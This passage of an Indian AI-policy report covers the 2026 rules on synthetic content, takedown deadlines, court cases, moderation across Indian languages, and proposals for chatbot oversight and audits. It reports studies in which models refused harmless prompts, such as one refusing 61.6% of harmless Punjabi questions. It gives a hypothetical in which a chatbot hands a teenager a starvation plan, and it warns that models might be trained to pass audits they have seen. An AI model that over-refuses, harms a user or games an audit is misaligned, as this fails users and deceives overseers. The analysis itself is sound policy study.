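*MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* reports that officials considered 36 hours too long once a post had gone viral (Singh, 2026). People who had complained about harmful posts also told the government that platforms were too slow, according to Outlook India. A correct decision after 36 hours does little for a woman whose face has been put on a pornographic image. MeitY says it was concerned about fraud by impersonation, intimate images made without consent, child abuse material and misinformation that threatens public order.

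Waghre thought platforms could not realistically decide within two or three hours what is unlawful, and expected them to rely more on automated systems. Singh reported fears that such systems would remove parody, satire and political commentary. The internet researcher Srinivas Kodali suspected a political motive, telling Outlook India that the state fears "an article going viral".

The two-hour limit is easier to defend than the three-hour one. It starts with a complaint from the person in the picture, and a moderator can usually see whether an image shows nudity. Impersonation takes more judgement, but complainants can recognise their own face and voice. The three-hour limit starts with an official's notice, which may concern any breach of law, including defamation or a threat to public order, and lawyers can disagree about those for months. Nobody appears to have measured how many lawful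 posts companies have removed because of the shorter limits, so the argument that they cause over-removal rests mainly on the companies' incentives, which all favour removal.

Under the amendment, a platform may also disclose a user's identity to the victim of unlawful synthetic content, "in accordance with applicable law". The rule does not expressly require a court order. Disclosure could help someone sue the maker of a sexual deepfake, but the Internet Freedom Foundation called the provision a "troubling addition", and Waghre asked whether a politician could use it to unmask a satirist.

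### Compliance since February

Platforms had ten days to prepare. On 25 February MeitY's S. Krishnan held a closed meeting with them and pointed back to the October draft. MediaNama (2026) then filed a freedom-of-information request asking whether the ministry had told companies to start preparing before it issued the final rules. Platforms could tell from the draft that labels were coming, but they could not build to the final requirements until they knew them. MeitY was still correcting the text on 26 February, when its *Corrigenda* (2026) replaced two mistaken references to criminal law.

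In April, MeitY proposed a stricter label that platforms would have to show for the whole duration of a video, and it took comments until 7 May, according to *MeitY proposes continuous labelling for AI-generated content* (2026). A continuous label would remain in short clips cut from a longer video, though a user could still crop it out of the frame. The proposal does not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026.

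The most detailed public record of enforcement comes from a case in the Gujarat High Court. Vikas Vijay Nair, who brought it in the public interest, argued that existing law could not control AI-generated videos that threatened public order and democracy. The companies in the case are Meta, Google, X, Reddit and Scribd, according to The Pioneer's *Gujarat HC issues notices to Meta, X, Google over PIL*. In its reply, the home ministry complained that it had sent one of them, apparently X, 94 notices since 2024 and received 13 formal responses, according to the order in Gujarat High Court's *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State Of Gujarat & Others* (2026).

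The ministry's other figures are more favorable to the company. The 94 notices listed 1,160 web addresses, and the company had disabled 864 of them, or about 74%, a much better record than it had for answering letters. All but one of the notices date from before 2026, so the figures are almost no help in judging how the company has coped with the three-hour limit.

The Gujarat government asked for more than the February rules provide. It wanted platforms to block content immediately when enforcement agencies told them to, without a prior hearing but with a review within a month. It also wanted them to remove deepfakes whether or not they carried an "AI Generated" label. Removing labeled videos makes sense for sexual deepfakes, which humiliate their victims even when labeled. But a label on political satire tells viewers that the video is not real, and removing the video would punish the person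 who followed the rules.

SCC Online (2026) reported that on 10 April the judges told the companies to join the Sahyog portal and meet the new time limits, and set the next hearing for 8 May. In August, X asked the court to modify its direction to join the portal. The court does not appear to have given a final decision.

Public figures have also gone directly to court. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered Meta and X to remove allegedly defamatory posts, including deepfakes, about the minister Nitin Gadkari, according to Open Magazine's *Bombay HC Orders Meta, X to Remove Alleged Deepfake Posts*. The posts linked Gadkari and his family to profits from the government's policy of blending ethanol into petrol. The court also ordered the platforms to identify the uploaders so that Gadkari could add them to the lawsuit. The judge, Justice Doctor, considered the claim before anyone lost their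 anonymity, a safeguard that the February rules do not clearly provide. But he thought platforms should be able to handle such content without a court case each time, according to Brut's *Bombay HC Orders Gadkari Deepfake Takedown. The Bigger AI Challenge Remains*.

More officials have become involved since February. In May the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a gazette notification on sending its own notices of unlawful content to intermediaries. In August the government pressed Meta to control harmful AI content, according to IBC World News' *Govt urges Meta to control harmful AI content* (2026).

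During protests in October, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading posts and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). "Misleading" is a wider category than "unlawful", which was also a problem in the fact-check case. But MeitY added that any action platforms took had to comply with the IT Act and the Rules.

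The December advisory partly addresses the critics' concerns by asking platforms to pass takedown notices on to the affected users. According to Hindustan Times, users would learn what action the platform took and which violation the notice alleged. They would then have a specific allegation to contest, although only after the post had been removed.

No platform appears to have lost its safe harbour under the February rules. That may mean companies are complying, or that the government prefers letters and advisories to a court case in which a judge might examine the rules.

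### How this differs from the streaming model

The rules place duties on companies that usually did not choose the content and have little reason to defend one video among millions, whereas a streaming service can defend a series it paid for.

The AI rules also have no equivalent of the DPCGC, so a user who disputes a platform's handling of a complaint goes straight to the government's appeal committee or to court. The DPCGC has heard so few appeals that users may not have lost much in practice, but a similar council could have developed public standards on satire or voice cloning. Only the government now interprets the rules outside the courts.

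The rules for streaming services and platforms differ most in the order of events. A series stays online while the streaming service considers a viewer's complaint, but a platform that receives an official's notice must take the video down before any argument, and this is the ordinary procedure. *Satluj* also disappeared before any hearing, but the Rules allow that for a streaming title only in an emergency.

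### AI-made series on streaming services

Part III, not the February rules, governs an AI-made series that a streaming service selects for its catalogue. The service must treat it like any other series and does not have to tell viewers that the actors are synthetic. MIB's unissued code might have changed that.

A streaming service could release a realistic drama in which AI generated every face and voice. When the producer uploads the trailer to YouTube, the platform must ask whether it is synthetic and label it. A fan who posts a scene on Instagram should get the same question. But the full series can run on the streaming service without a label. This is reasonable for most fiction, because viewers don't mistake a drama for a recording of real events. It is harder to justify for a docudrama that uses a convincing copy of a real politician's voice to deliver an invented speech.

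The time limits are uneven too. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself on Instagram can demand that the platform act within two hours. If the same footage appeared in a series on a streaming service, the Code would give the company fifteen days to address her complaint. She could still go to court or the police, and a large service would have strong reasons to act sooner.

MIB's November 2026 advisory, which lists AI-generated content among nine areas of concern, is the closest thing to guidance on AI for streaming services. Hindustan Times reported that it came less than two weeks after similar directions to television channels. The ministry's letter to the channels indicates what the ministry means by care with AI. According to The Indian Awaaz's *I&B Ministry Advises TV Channels to Exercise Caution in AI Use* (2026), the ministry told them to use AI tools only in an "assistive"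 capacity, protect the accuracy and authenticity of news, and strengthen their editorial checks.

That advice suits a newsroom, where a synthetic image can mislead viewers about what happened. If the ministry applied the same limit to entertainment, a drama made entirely with AI would go against the advice even if it broke no rule.

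## Ratings, complaints and filters in many languages

To rate a drama or judge a complaint about a video, a person or a program has to understand its words, which in India may be in any of dozens of languages. The Eighth Schedule to the Constitution lists 22, not including English, while the 2011 census found 121 with at least 10,000 speakers. The Schedule leaves out some large languages, such as Bhojpuri, the mother tongue of about 50 million people, which the census counted as a form of Hindi.

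People also mix languages and scripts when they write online. Bhatia and Elswah (2025) surveyed Tamil speakers about this for *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, a report for an American digital rights group. According to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*, they explained that Tamil on social media often includes English words, or is written in Latin letters because they are easier to type.

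### The language of notices and complaints

Platforms have a limited language duty. Under MeitY's October 2022 amendment, an intermediary must publish its rules, privacy policy and user agreement "in English or any language specified in the Eighth Schedule", for use by each person "in the language of his choice". The "or" suggests English alone is enough, and PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules* (2023) repeats the "or" without comment. The reference to the user's choice suggests a company must offer all 22 scheduled languages. Under either reading, the rule doesn't help someone who speaks only Bhojpuri, which is not in the Eighth Schedule, and it doesn't cover the complaint form or the company's reply.

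Part III places no comparable duty on streaming services. A rating such as U/A 13+ needs no translation, but a descriptor such as "substance abuse" does, and a service may write it in English for a Bengali film. The grievance officer must be based in India but need not read the complainant's language. If a viewer complains in Odia to an officer who reads only Hindi and English, the fifteen-day deadline still applies, and the Rules do not specify who should translate.

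The DPCGC does not appear to have said publicly which languages it accepts complaints in. IAMAI says its members are committed to giving consumers the tools to make informed decisions and have their grievances addressed. A viewer who reads only Kannada would need those tools to include a complaint form in Kannada.

Regional services belong to the same councils as the large national ones. The DPCGC's first 14 members included Hoichoi, which makes Bengali films and series, and Reeldrama, an Assamese service. The Telugu service aha was one of ten companies that had earlier confirmed they would join, according to exchange4media's *IAMAI forms Digital Publisher Content Grievances Council*. It was not among the 14 but may have joined later.

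Hoichoi's membership gives its Bengali viewers the same right of appeal as Netflix subscribers. But the board's seven members cannot know every language its services use. A member who does not know Bengali would have to judge a Hoichoi series from subtitles, probably supplied by the company whose decision is under appeal. The few appeals whose details became public concerned services that work mainly in Hindi, so nobody outside the councils knows how they would handle an appeal about a series in another language.

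### Can dubbing change a rating?

Dubbing can change the swearing in a series, the innuendo in its songs and the insults aimed at a caste or religion, all of which a rater has to consider, though it leaves the nudity and violence unchanged. The Rules do not specify whether a service must rate each language version separately. The CBFC, by contrast, treats the dubbed version of a cinema film as a separate application.

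For many titles the question makes no difference. The heroin drama would stay at about U/A 16+ even if a Tamil dub softened the swearing, because its subject sets the rating. The question matters more for a comedy whose rating depends only on its swearing. If the Malayalam original uses mild slang and the Hindi dub replaces it with obscenities, U/A 13+ could be right for the original and too low for the dub. A "strong language" descriptor would also be accurate for the dub but not for the original.

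Subtitles raise a smaller version of the problem. If a subtitler translates a mild Marathi insult as a strong English one, the scene becomes harsher for viewers who rely on the subtitles. A service could deal with both cases by having someone check each soundtrack and set of subtitles, then rating the whole title by its strongest version. This would cost very little compared with dubbing, but it would occasionally keep teenagers from watching a mild version that suits them.

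### How well AI systems recognise harm in Indian languages

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that AI systems judge harmful content less consistently in Indian languages than in English. Their estimates of the gap differ, largely because they tested different things.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten language models on 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, 125 of them harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts into twelve languages, and GPT-4o labelled all 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The twelve versions of a prompt all received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Models did better in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where they more often refused or gave unclear answers. One model refused 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi. For the question "Are Brahmins superior to other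 castes?", GPT-4o labelled the response unsafe in English and Hindi, but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

The 12.8% figure overstates the problem because one different label out of twelve counts as disagreement. Even if all twelve answers were equally safe, a labeller that was 90% accurate would label them all correctly only about 28% of the time. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so some of the measured disagreement came from labelling errors. The ranking of languages is more reliable than the 12.8% figure.

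That study looked at how models answer questions, but a platform needs to know how they judge other people's posts. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested this in Urdu. Five models classified Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then classified English translations of the same posts. Depending on the model, 15.9% to 31.6% of the labels changed, and 2.4% to 9.9% of posts were labelled normal in Urdu but harmful in English. The two small open models did much worse than the three from leading companies. The researchers compared each model only with itself, so their figures show inconsistency but not which label was right.

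Mixed language causes a different kind of error. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) took 3,017 English posts that people had labelled as hateful or harmless and made two more versions of each, one in Tamil mixed with English and one in Tamil. They trained a hate detector on English and set it to allow posts, flag them or send them to a human reviewer.

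| Version of the post | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed | Posts sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Tamil mixed with English | 10.4% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 6.0% | 0.9% | 63.7% |

The system allowed less hate in Tamil than in English, but only because it had low confidence on most posts and sent them to human reviewers. Mixing Tamil into the posts changed the decision for 26.5% of them. A sentence saying that there is nothing bad about being a Muslim went from "review" to "flag". The detector was a small model of an older type, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the filters large platforms use now. But the results show that when a company tunes a filter on English, people who write the way many Tamil speakers do would wait longer for a decision and lose more harmless posts.

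According to *Think Outside the Data* (2025), companies' usual tools for preparing and classifying text were designed for English and make critical errors in Tamil, partly because Tamil has much more complex word forms.

The most encouraging result comes from *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model specifically for filtering, using English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harm and false alarms, was 0.891 for English prompts and averaged 0.879 for the Indian languages. That gap is much smaller than the other studies suggest. But the researchers made their test sentences with Google Translate, which produces tidy text in the standard script, and people rarely type that way in comment threads.

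Scores also fell for harms specific to Indian culture and for languages missing from the training data, down to 0.753 for Konkani prompts. Bramhecha and colleagues reported that, in a separate test, the filter wrongly blocked none of the harmless prompts. But their percentages are consistent only if almost every prompt in that test counted as harmful, perhaps all but one of 450, so the result is no evidence of how often the filter blocks harmless prompts.

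*IndicSafe* and *IndicGuard* together cover 17 of the 22 languages. Neither has results for Bodo, Kashmiri, Manipuri, Santali or Sindhi, although Santali and Kashmiri each have more than six million speakers.

Governments have tested Indian languages less than researchers have. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test for AI safety institutes and similar offices in Singapore, Japan, Britain and elsewhere. India did not take part, and Telugu was the only Indian language among the ten tested. Safeguards in every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English results, but Telugu may have done worse than that suggests. One of the two models replied in English to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in the datasets, and the only person checking the answers marked some as harmless because they made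 no sense. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise on AI agents that added Hindi.

Most of this research concerns text, but the February 2026 rules on synthetic content cover only audio, images and video. Models also answer questions about images less accurately in Indian languages. In *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together scored 8.3 points lower in Hindi than in English on matched questions about images, and 5.5 points lower in Telugu. A moderator who asks in Hindi whether a video shows a riot may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks in English.

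### A surname, a boast and an insult

Whether a word is offensive can depend on who says it and where. "Chamar" is the name of a large community in northern India that traditionally worked with leather and that other castes once treated as untouchable. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that it is an ordinary surname in Bihar, like Paswan and Dusadh. In Punjab, the singer Ginni Mahi used it with pride in her song "Danger Chamar". But the Supreme Court held in 2008 that using the word in public to humiliate a member of the community is an offence under a law that protects the Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups once treated as untouchable.

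Suppose a platform receives four posts containing the word:

- a news report that a candidate named Chamar has won a seat
- a clip of Mahi's song
- an insult that a student aims at a classmate
- the classmate's screenshot of the insult, posted to complain about it.

Of the four posts, only the one that uses the word as an insult should come down. A list of banned words would remove all four, including the victim's complaint, and a filter whose developers had never heard the word would probably leave all four up.

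A language model can do better because it can consider the rest of the sentence, but it may also have learned the prejudice. In examples from *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a model asked to complete a sentence about "unclean" or stigmatised work filled the gap with "Chamar". Many of the models in that study were small or old, and it tested what they write, not what they would remove. Newer models can link names to castes. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* reports 93.3% accuracy in recognising Scheduled Castes from names in Bihar. This helps a filter recognise the insult, but the filter usually cannot tell the speaker's caste, which often decides whether the word is a boast or an attack.

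Raters of streaming titles have an easier task because they can see the whole story. A drama about caste violence may need a landlord to use a caste slur, and the rater can see that the script condemns him. Dubbing the drama into Tamil is harder, because fewer viewers in Tamil Nadu would know the slur. The translator must either keep it, and lose much of its force, or replace it with the name of a local community and perhaps offend people whom the original never mentioned.

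### People who know the language

A moderator from Bihar would sort the four posts in seconds, but platforms do not generally organise their work around such people. Trust and safety staff told Bhatia and Elswah that most Western companies apply one global moderation strategy whatever the language. X and TikTok also cut moderation staff in 2025 and relied more on automation, and Meta narrowed its automated scanning to fewer kinds of content, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Hate Speech Crisis and the Myth of Neutral Platforms* (2026).

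An older study by the Centre for Internet & Society also found that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube named caste in their hate speech and harassment policies only years after they entered the Indian market. Many forms for reporting posts listed race and gender but still left out caste, so victims had no accurate category to choose. Equality Labs, which campaigns against caste discrimination, reported on a newer social network in *Caste, Race, and Religious Hate Speech On Bluesky* (2025). The report criticised filters that reflect North American or European conditions and miss regional and coded terms. It called for lists of South Asian slurs, training on caste and religion, and more moderators.

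Hiring more staff would perhaps cost less than companies imply. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in 2022. Five months later, Twitter had removed only 20.4% of the hateful ones. The researchers estimated that reviewers working with an AI filter could prevent 80% of users' exposure to hate in English for about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The cost depends heavily on the language, since Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for comparable results. English was the only one of the eight languages that is widely used in India, and nobody appears to have made the same calculation for Hindi or for smaller languages such as Assamese.

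### The case for AI in ratings and complaints

The tools for this work are improving. In its makers' tests, *IndicGuard*'s F1 score was on average about 0.056 higher than that of CultureGuard, a filter from the year before, across the Indian languages both cover. In the institutes' joint test, an AI judge and the human checker agreed on 85% of Telugu answers. Indian projects also now supply some of what was missing. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested Sarvam-M, a language model that an Indian company adapted for Indian languages, with harmful prompts from a collection published by AI4Bharat, a research group in Chennai. None of the tests of harmful content described above included the leading models of late 2026, which are probably better.

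The main argument for using these systems in streaming is coverage. A panel of seven people cannot read 22 languages, but one model can work in most of them, at any hour. It could transcribe each soundtrack of a series and list every passage with swearing, drug use or caste insults and when it occurs. A human rater would then check the list and choose the rating. The same method could find dubs that are harsher than the original, or films rated differently on two services, which nobody seems to look for at present. Small services would gain most. *IndicGuard* is small enough to have been trained on two modest graphics processors, and a company like Hoichoi should be able to afford a similar tool for scripts.

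One good reason to keep the human rater is that classifiers often mistake quoted hateful language for hate, as Tonneau and colleagues found, and much of a drama is dialogue the writer may not endorse. A system that counted insults would rate a film against caste violence more strictly than a cheerful film with a casteist message. It could still give the rater a useful list of scenes, as long as it did not choose the rating.

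Models are even better suited to handling complaints. Someone has to pick out the few that concern the Code, and a parent whose complaint is missed may never get an answer. A model could accept a complaint in Santali or as a voice message, translate it, identify the title and suggest which part of the Code it concerns. It could then draft a reply in the viewer's language for the grievance officer to correct and sign.

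Using AI to handle complaints would benefit people who never write now because the form is in English. The services can handle today's few hundred complaints a month without it. If many of these people began to complain, the officers would need it, and the councils might finally hear appeals about Bengali or Telugu titles.

Translation is the weak point in this plan, because the officer or the board would judge the complaint by its English version. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that when two programs translated the same Urdu posts, the models gave both translations the same label only 77 to 86% of the time. If the translation softened an insult, the complaint would look like an overreaction. The officer should therefore receive the original with the translation, and someone who reads the language should check any complaint that the service intends to reject.

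Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested a simple way to decide which cases need such a reader. They ran the detector on the original English version of each post and on a Tamil-English version, and sent the post to a person whenever the two decisions differed. False flags on harmless posts fell from 10.4% to 4.6% and missed hate from 1.1% to 0.3%, while the share of posts needing review rose from 29.7% to 35.5%. A complaints desk could apply the same rule to a complaint and its translation. The rule would add delay for people who mix languages, so the councils would have to hire enough readers to keep within fifteen days.

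Social media platforms handle far more content, and the strongest evidence for using AI there is for sorting posts for human review. None of the filters that Tonneau and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1, a leading model at the time, could reliably decide which tweets were hateful. But the 3.2% of tweets that the best filters scored highest included about half of the hateful ones, so reviewers who started with those would find that half quickly. The filters performed particularly poorly outside European languages, so a platform would need to repeat the test in Odia or Punjabi before relying on a filter in those languages.

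ThePrint quoted a professor who wanted technology to "assist—not replace—human judgement in content moderation". This is easy when software sorts complaints, because a mistake delays one viewer and a person can correct it. It is much harder when an official's notice gives a platform three hours to remove a post. A company with no Odia reader on duty will in practice act on the software's output without review, or take the post down.

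## How the three levels would handle three kinds of AI content

An AI-made serial on a streaming service fits India's three-level system fairly well. A fake video of a politician fits it badly, and a chatbot's private answer to a teenager hardly fits at all. The table shows how the rules in force in early December 2026 would treat each.

| | AI-made serial in Hindi | Fake video of a politician in Tamil | Chatbot's answer to a teenager in Hindi |
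|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher under Part III | The streaming service | Nobody, unless a news site runs it | Probably nobody |
| Rating or label | Age rating before release | "Synthetic" label on posting, no age rating | None for text |
| Who can complain | Anyone | Anyone, but the politician gets the shortest deadline | The teenager, or a parent who finds out |
| First decision due | 15 days | 2 hours after the politician complains, 3 hours after an official notice, 7 days for most others | 7 days if the company is an intermediary, otherwise no deadline |
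| Appeal | Industry council, then a committee of officials | The government's appeal committee | The same committee if the company is an intermediary, otherwise a court |
| Remedy in time? | Often | For the politician, usually; for someone who posted a genuine video, rarely | Rarely |

### A serial with a new episode every day

Suppose a service releases a daily Hindi family serial in which AI generated every face, voice and set. The service has rated the serial U/A 13+. In episode 40 a student attempts suicide, and a parent thinks the scene is too detailed for a thirteen-year-old.

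The parent complains that evening. If the service takes its full fifteen days to refuse and the parent appeals at once, the council has another fifteen days to decide. By then thirty more episodes will have come out. The council can still order a higher rating and a warning card, which will help families who start the serial later but not the children who watched episode 40 in its first week.

A series that producers are still generating is harder to rate correctly than a finished one, because the rater cannot yet judge its overall tone. Daily television serials have posed this problem for decades, but AI makes serials much cheaper to produce. A service that now releases four series a month might release forty, and the Rules do not limit how many titles one employee may rate.

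The council would be less useful to an actress who recognised her face on one of the characters. The Code of Ethics does not mention likeness, so she would have to argue that another law already prohibits the serial. Even if the council agreed, it could order an apology or a disclaimer but could not make the service remove her face, so she would do better in court.

A disclaimer could also tell viewers that the actors are synthetic, but the council can require one only for a breach of the Code, which contains no duty to disclose AI. The serial might still end up with a label if the producers used a public video generator whose owner counts as an intermediary. The owner must label realistic output, and the producers would have to show the label or crop it out.

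### A Tamil video 36 hours before an election

Suppose a video appears on a social media platform 36 hours before Tamil Nadu votes. In it, a candidate appears to admit, in Tamil, to taking a bribe. The person who posted the video made it with AI and did not declare this, so it is labelled only if the platform's own check detected it.

Part III gives the candidate no publisher to complain to, because the platform did not choose the video and the person who posted it is an ordinary user. If a Tamil news website runs the clip as genuine, the candidate can complain to the website, which is a publisher. But it would have fifteen days to answer, and the Bombay High Court has suspended the website's duty to follow the Code. Extending the streaming procedure to platforms would not help the candidate either, because the election would be over before the first decision was due.

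The February 2026 rules give the platform two hours to act, counted from the candidate's own complaint. If a voter reports the fake instead, the complaint is an ordinary one, and the platform generally has seven days to resolve it. An official can send a notice with a three-hour deadline, but an opposition candidate may not want to depend on officials of a government the candidate is trying to defeat.

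Now suppose the video is genuine and the candidate falsely calls it a deepfake. The moderator has the same two hours to decide whether the voice is real, perhaps late at night with few Tamil readers on duty. Removing the video is the safe choice, since the rules set no penalty for a wrong removal. The person who posted it can complain to the platform, which has seven days to answer, and then appeal to the government's Grievance Appellate Committee, which aims to decide within thirty days, but Tamil Nadu would have voted long before the appeal was decided.

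The streaming procedure would therefore favour the person who posted the video over the candidate, and the platform procedure does the reverse. An industry council could not settle such a case before the vote under either procedure, but it could publish its reasoning afterwards, which would give moderators firmer guidance for the next election.

### A chatbot's answer that nobody else sees

A fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot in Hindi how to lose ten kilos before a school function, and it gives her a plan that amounts to starving herself.

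The company behind the chatbot is probably not a publisher, because Part III covers news and catalogues of films and series. It may not be an intermediary with safe harbour either. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted for MeitY by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says safe harbour would probably not extend to many AI systems that generate or modify content. It calls for amendments to settle how the Act's terms "intermediary" and "publisher" apply to AI.

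In July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha asked the government whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether it would issue guidelines separating systems that lead users to other people's content from systems that generate their own. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the answer depended on the nature of the service and the functions it performed, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He announced no guidelines. The reply is legally cautious, and a single answer for every AI product might well be wrong, but the girl's family would still not know where to complain.

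If the company is an intermediary, it must have a grievance officer, and the family can appeal to the government's committee. If it is not, it has no safe harbour and is more exposed in court, but it does not have to run a complaints desk. A family that wants a quick correction more than a lawsuit would be worse off in the second case.

The rules on synthetic content do not help, because they leave out plain text. In August, however, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the government was conscious of the threat from synthetic "audio, video and text", according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

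Most such answers would never lead to a complaint. Thousands of people can see a misrated film, but only the girl saw this answer, and she may have been pleased with it. A grievance officer would need the record of the conversation to check a complaint, because asking the same question again may produce a sensible reply.

Taking the answer down would also achieve little, since the girl has already read it. It would be more useful to change how the chatbot responds to the next teenager, but no rule clearly gives a council or the appeal committee the power to order that. MeitY came closest in January 2026, when it made X review how Grok handles prompts. That worked because X had a social media platform and did not want to lose its safe harbour. A company that runs only a chatbot, and may never have had safe harbour, would have less to fear from the same letter.

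### Twelve appeals and ten million items a day

The DPCGC closed twelve appeals between September 2021 and July 2022, its first eleven months of reporting. Suppose AI systems produce ten million items a day for Indian users, counting images, videos and chatbot answers. This illustrative number is probably low, since one popular chatbot could exceed it. Suppose also that 5% of complainants appeal, a rough estimate from the streaming services' figures for November 2023.

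Over the same 334 days, AI systems would produce 3.34 billion items. The number of appeals would then depend on how often people complained.

| Complaints per item | Complaints in 334 days | Appeals | Compared with the DPCGC's twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,340 | 167 | 14 times as many |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,400 | 1,670 | 139 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 334,000 | 16,700 | About 1,400 times as many |

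At the middle rate, a board that sat every weekday would have to decide seven appeals a day, in many languages.

The DPCGC has never received many appeals, so it could no doubt hear more than twelve a year. At its 2025 pace, the advertising council ASCI receives about 750 complaints in eleven months. A body of ASCI's size could handle the lowest rate in the table but would fall far behind at the middle one.

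Companies can expand Level I by hiring staff or using AI to sort complaints. A council is harder to expand because people value its decisions for the attention that a few independent members give to each case. Private answers pose the opposite problem, because they might produce very few complaints, and a council would then have no way of knowing how many teenagers had received advice like the girl's.

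### What the government has proposed

The AI guidelines of November 2025 would give AI companies something close to Level I. Ravindran's committee wanted firms that deploy AI to run complaint channels that are easy to find, respond promptly, and are "available in multiple languages and formats". It also wanted firms to use the complaints to improve their products, which is the remedy missing from the chatbot example. The committee recommended making complaint mechanisms mandatory, though most of its other safeguards are voluntary.

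The committee listed the Grievance Appellate Committee among the existing government agencies that would handle grievances in their own fields, but did not propose an industry council to hear appeals. The result would resemble the streaming system without Level II.

The committee suggested an AI Governance Group of officials and regulators, advised by outside experts, to coordinate policy. The illustrative list of members includes MeitY and the home, external affairs and telecom departments but leaves out MIB, which has overseen the streaming councils since 2021. If the government wants to learn from that experience, it ought to include MIB.

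Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", unlike the European Union's. The committee reasoned that existing laws can deal with many AI risks, that detailed rules would burden a young industry, and that voluntary measures would produce evidence for binding rules later. But the government said in December 2025 that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems and that regulators in each sector would enforce the law, according to its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025).

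Critics doubt that Indian companies will comply unless they are forced to. Law School Policy Review (2026), an Indian legal journal, pointed to weak enforcement, slow regulators and low compliance where duties are not binding. Streaming services often left out tobacco warnings even though the law required them, which supports the critics. But most services had age ratings before 2021, when no law required them. Firms seem readier to adopt a safeguard when their customers want it.

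The government moved towards an AI law during 2026. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and said that industry must take "primary responsibility" for the risks, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The harms he listed included psychological disorders, which could bring cases like the girl's within a future law. On 23 October he said that the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). By early December the paper was late, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

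### Rating the system and sampling its answers

Nobody can rate ten million items a day before people see them, so one proposed solution is to rate the system that produces them. A chatbot company could give its whole app a rating such as U/A 16+ and provide a parental lock, as a streaming service does for a series. In the November 2025 guidelines, the committee suggested rewarding firms that adopt voluntary safeguards with public certifications, ratings or government endorsement. It also cited a voluntary standard from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Neither is an age rating, but an age rating could use the same mechanisms.

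An app such as a chatbot is harder to rate than a film because the company can update it after it has been rated. The rating would have to lapse with each major update. The app would also need testing in each language, because models that behave well in English are less consistent in Odia or Punjabi.

The rating should not decide whether the app may launch, because the wait for bodies that could approve games stalled the 2023 gaming rules. The guidelines also advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. Chatbot companies could rate their own products from the first day, as streaming services did.

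Someone would still have to check the ratings. The committee proposed third-party audits, among other measures, to support voluntary compliance. An auditor could ask the chatbot 1,000 prepared questions in Hindi, written as a teenager might write them, and have Hindi readers grade the answers. The auditor would not need to read any real child's conversations, or ask more questions if the chatbot gave more answers each day, because the precision of a sample depends almost entirely on its own size.

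One reader would need about 33 hours to check 1,000 answers at two minutes each. Twenty-two readers, one for each language in the Eighth Schedule, could check 22,000 answers in just over four working days each. Hearing 1,670 appeals would take far longer.

Sampling can miss rare failures. If none of the 1,000 answers were dangerous, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%. If Indian teenagers asked 100,000 such questions a day, as many as 300 of the answers might still be dangerous. Complaints can reveal some of those cases, so a complaints system would still be useful alongside audits. Auditors would also have to keep their questions secret and change them often, because a company could train its model to pass a test it had seen.

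Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* also warns that if audits have no legal force, careful companies may bear the cost while careless ones avoid it, and dominant firms may bend the standards to suit themselves. It calls for clear audit rules and independent oversight of the auditors. The DPCGC's history supports the concern about dominant firms to some extent, since employees of Amazon and Netflix sat on its first board. Even an honest auditor would face some pressure if the company being audited paid the bill and could choose a different auditor the next year.

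### An appeal body that can fine

Mohanty, who helped write the guidelines, already supports the idea of a Level II body for AI. Seven months before the guidelines were released, Mohanty suggested in *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* (2025) that India explore, in the long term, industry-led self-regulatory organisations to help ensure that firms in certain high-risk sectors kept to voluntary AI codes. The proposal is cautious and leaves control with the industry.

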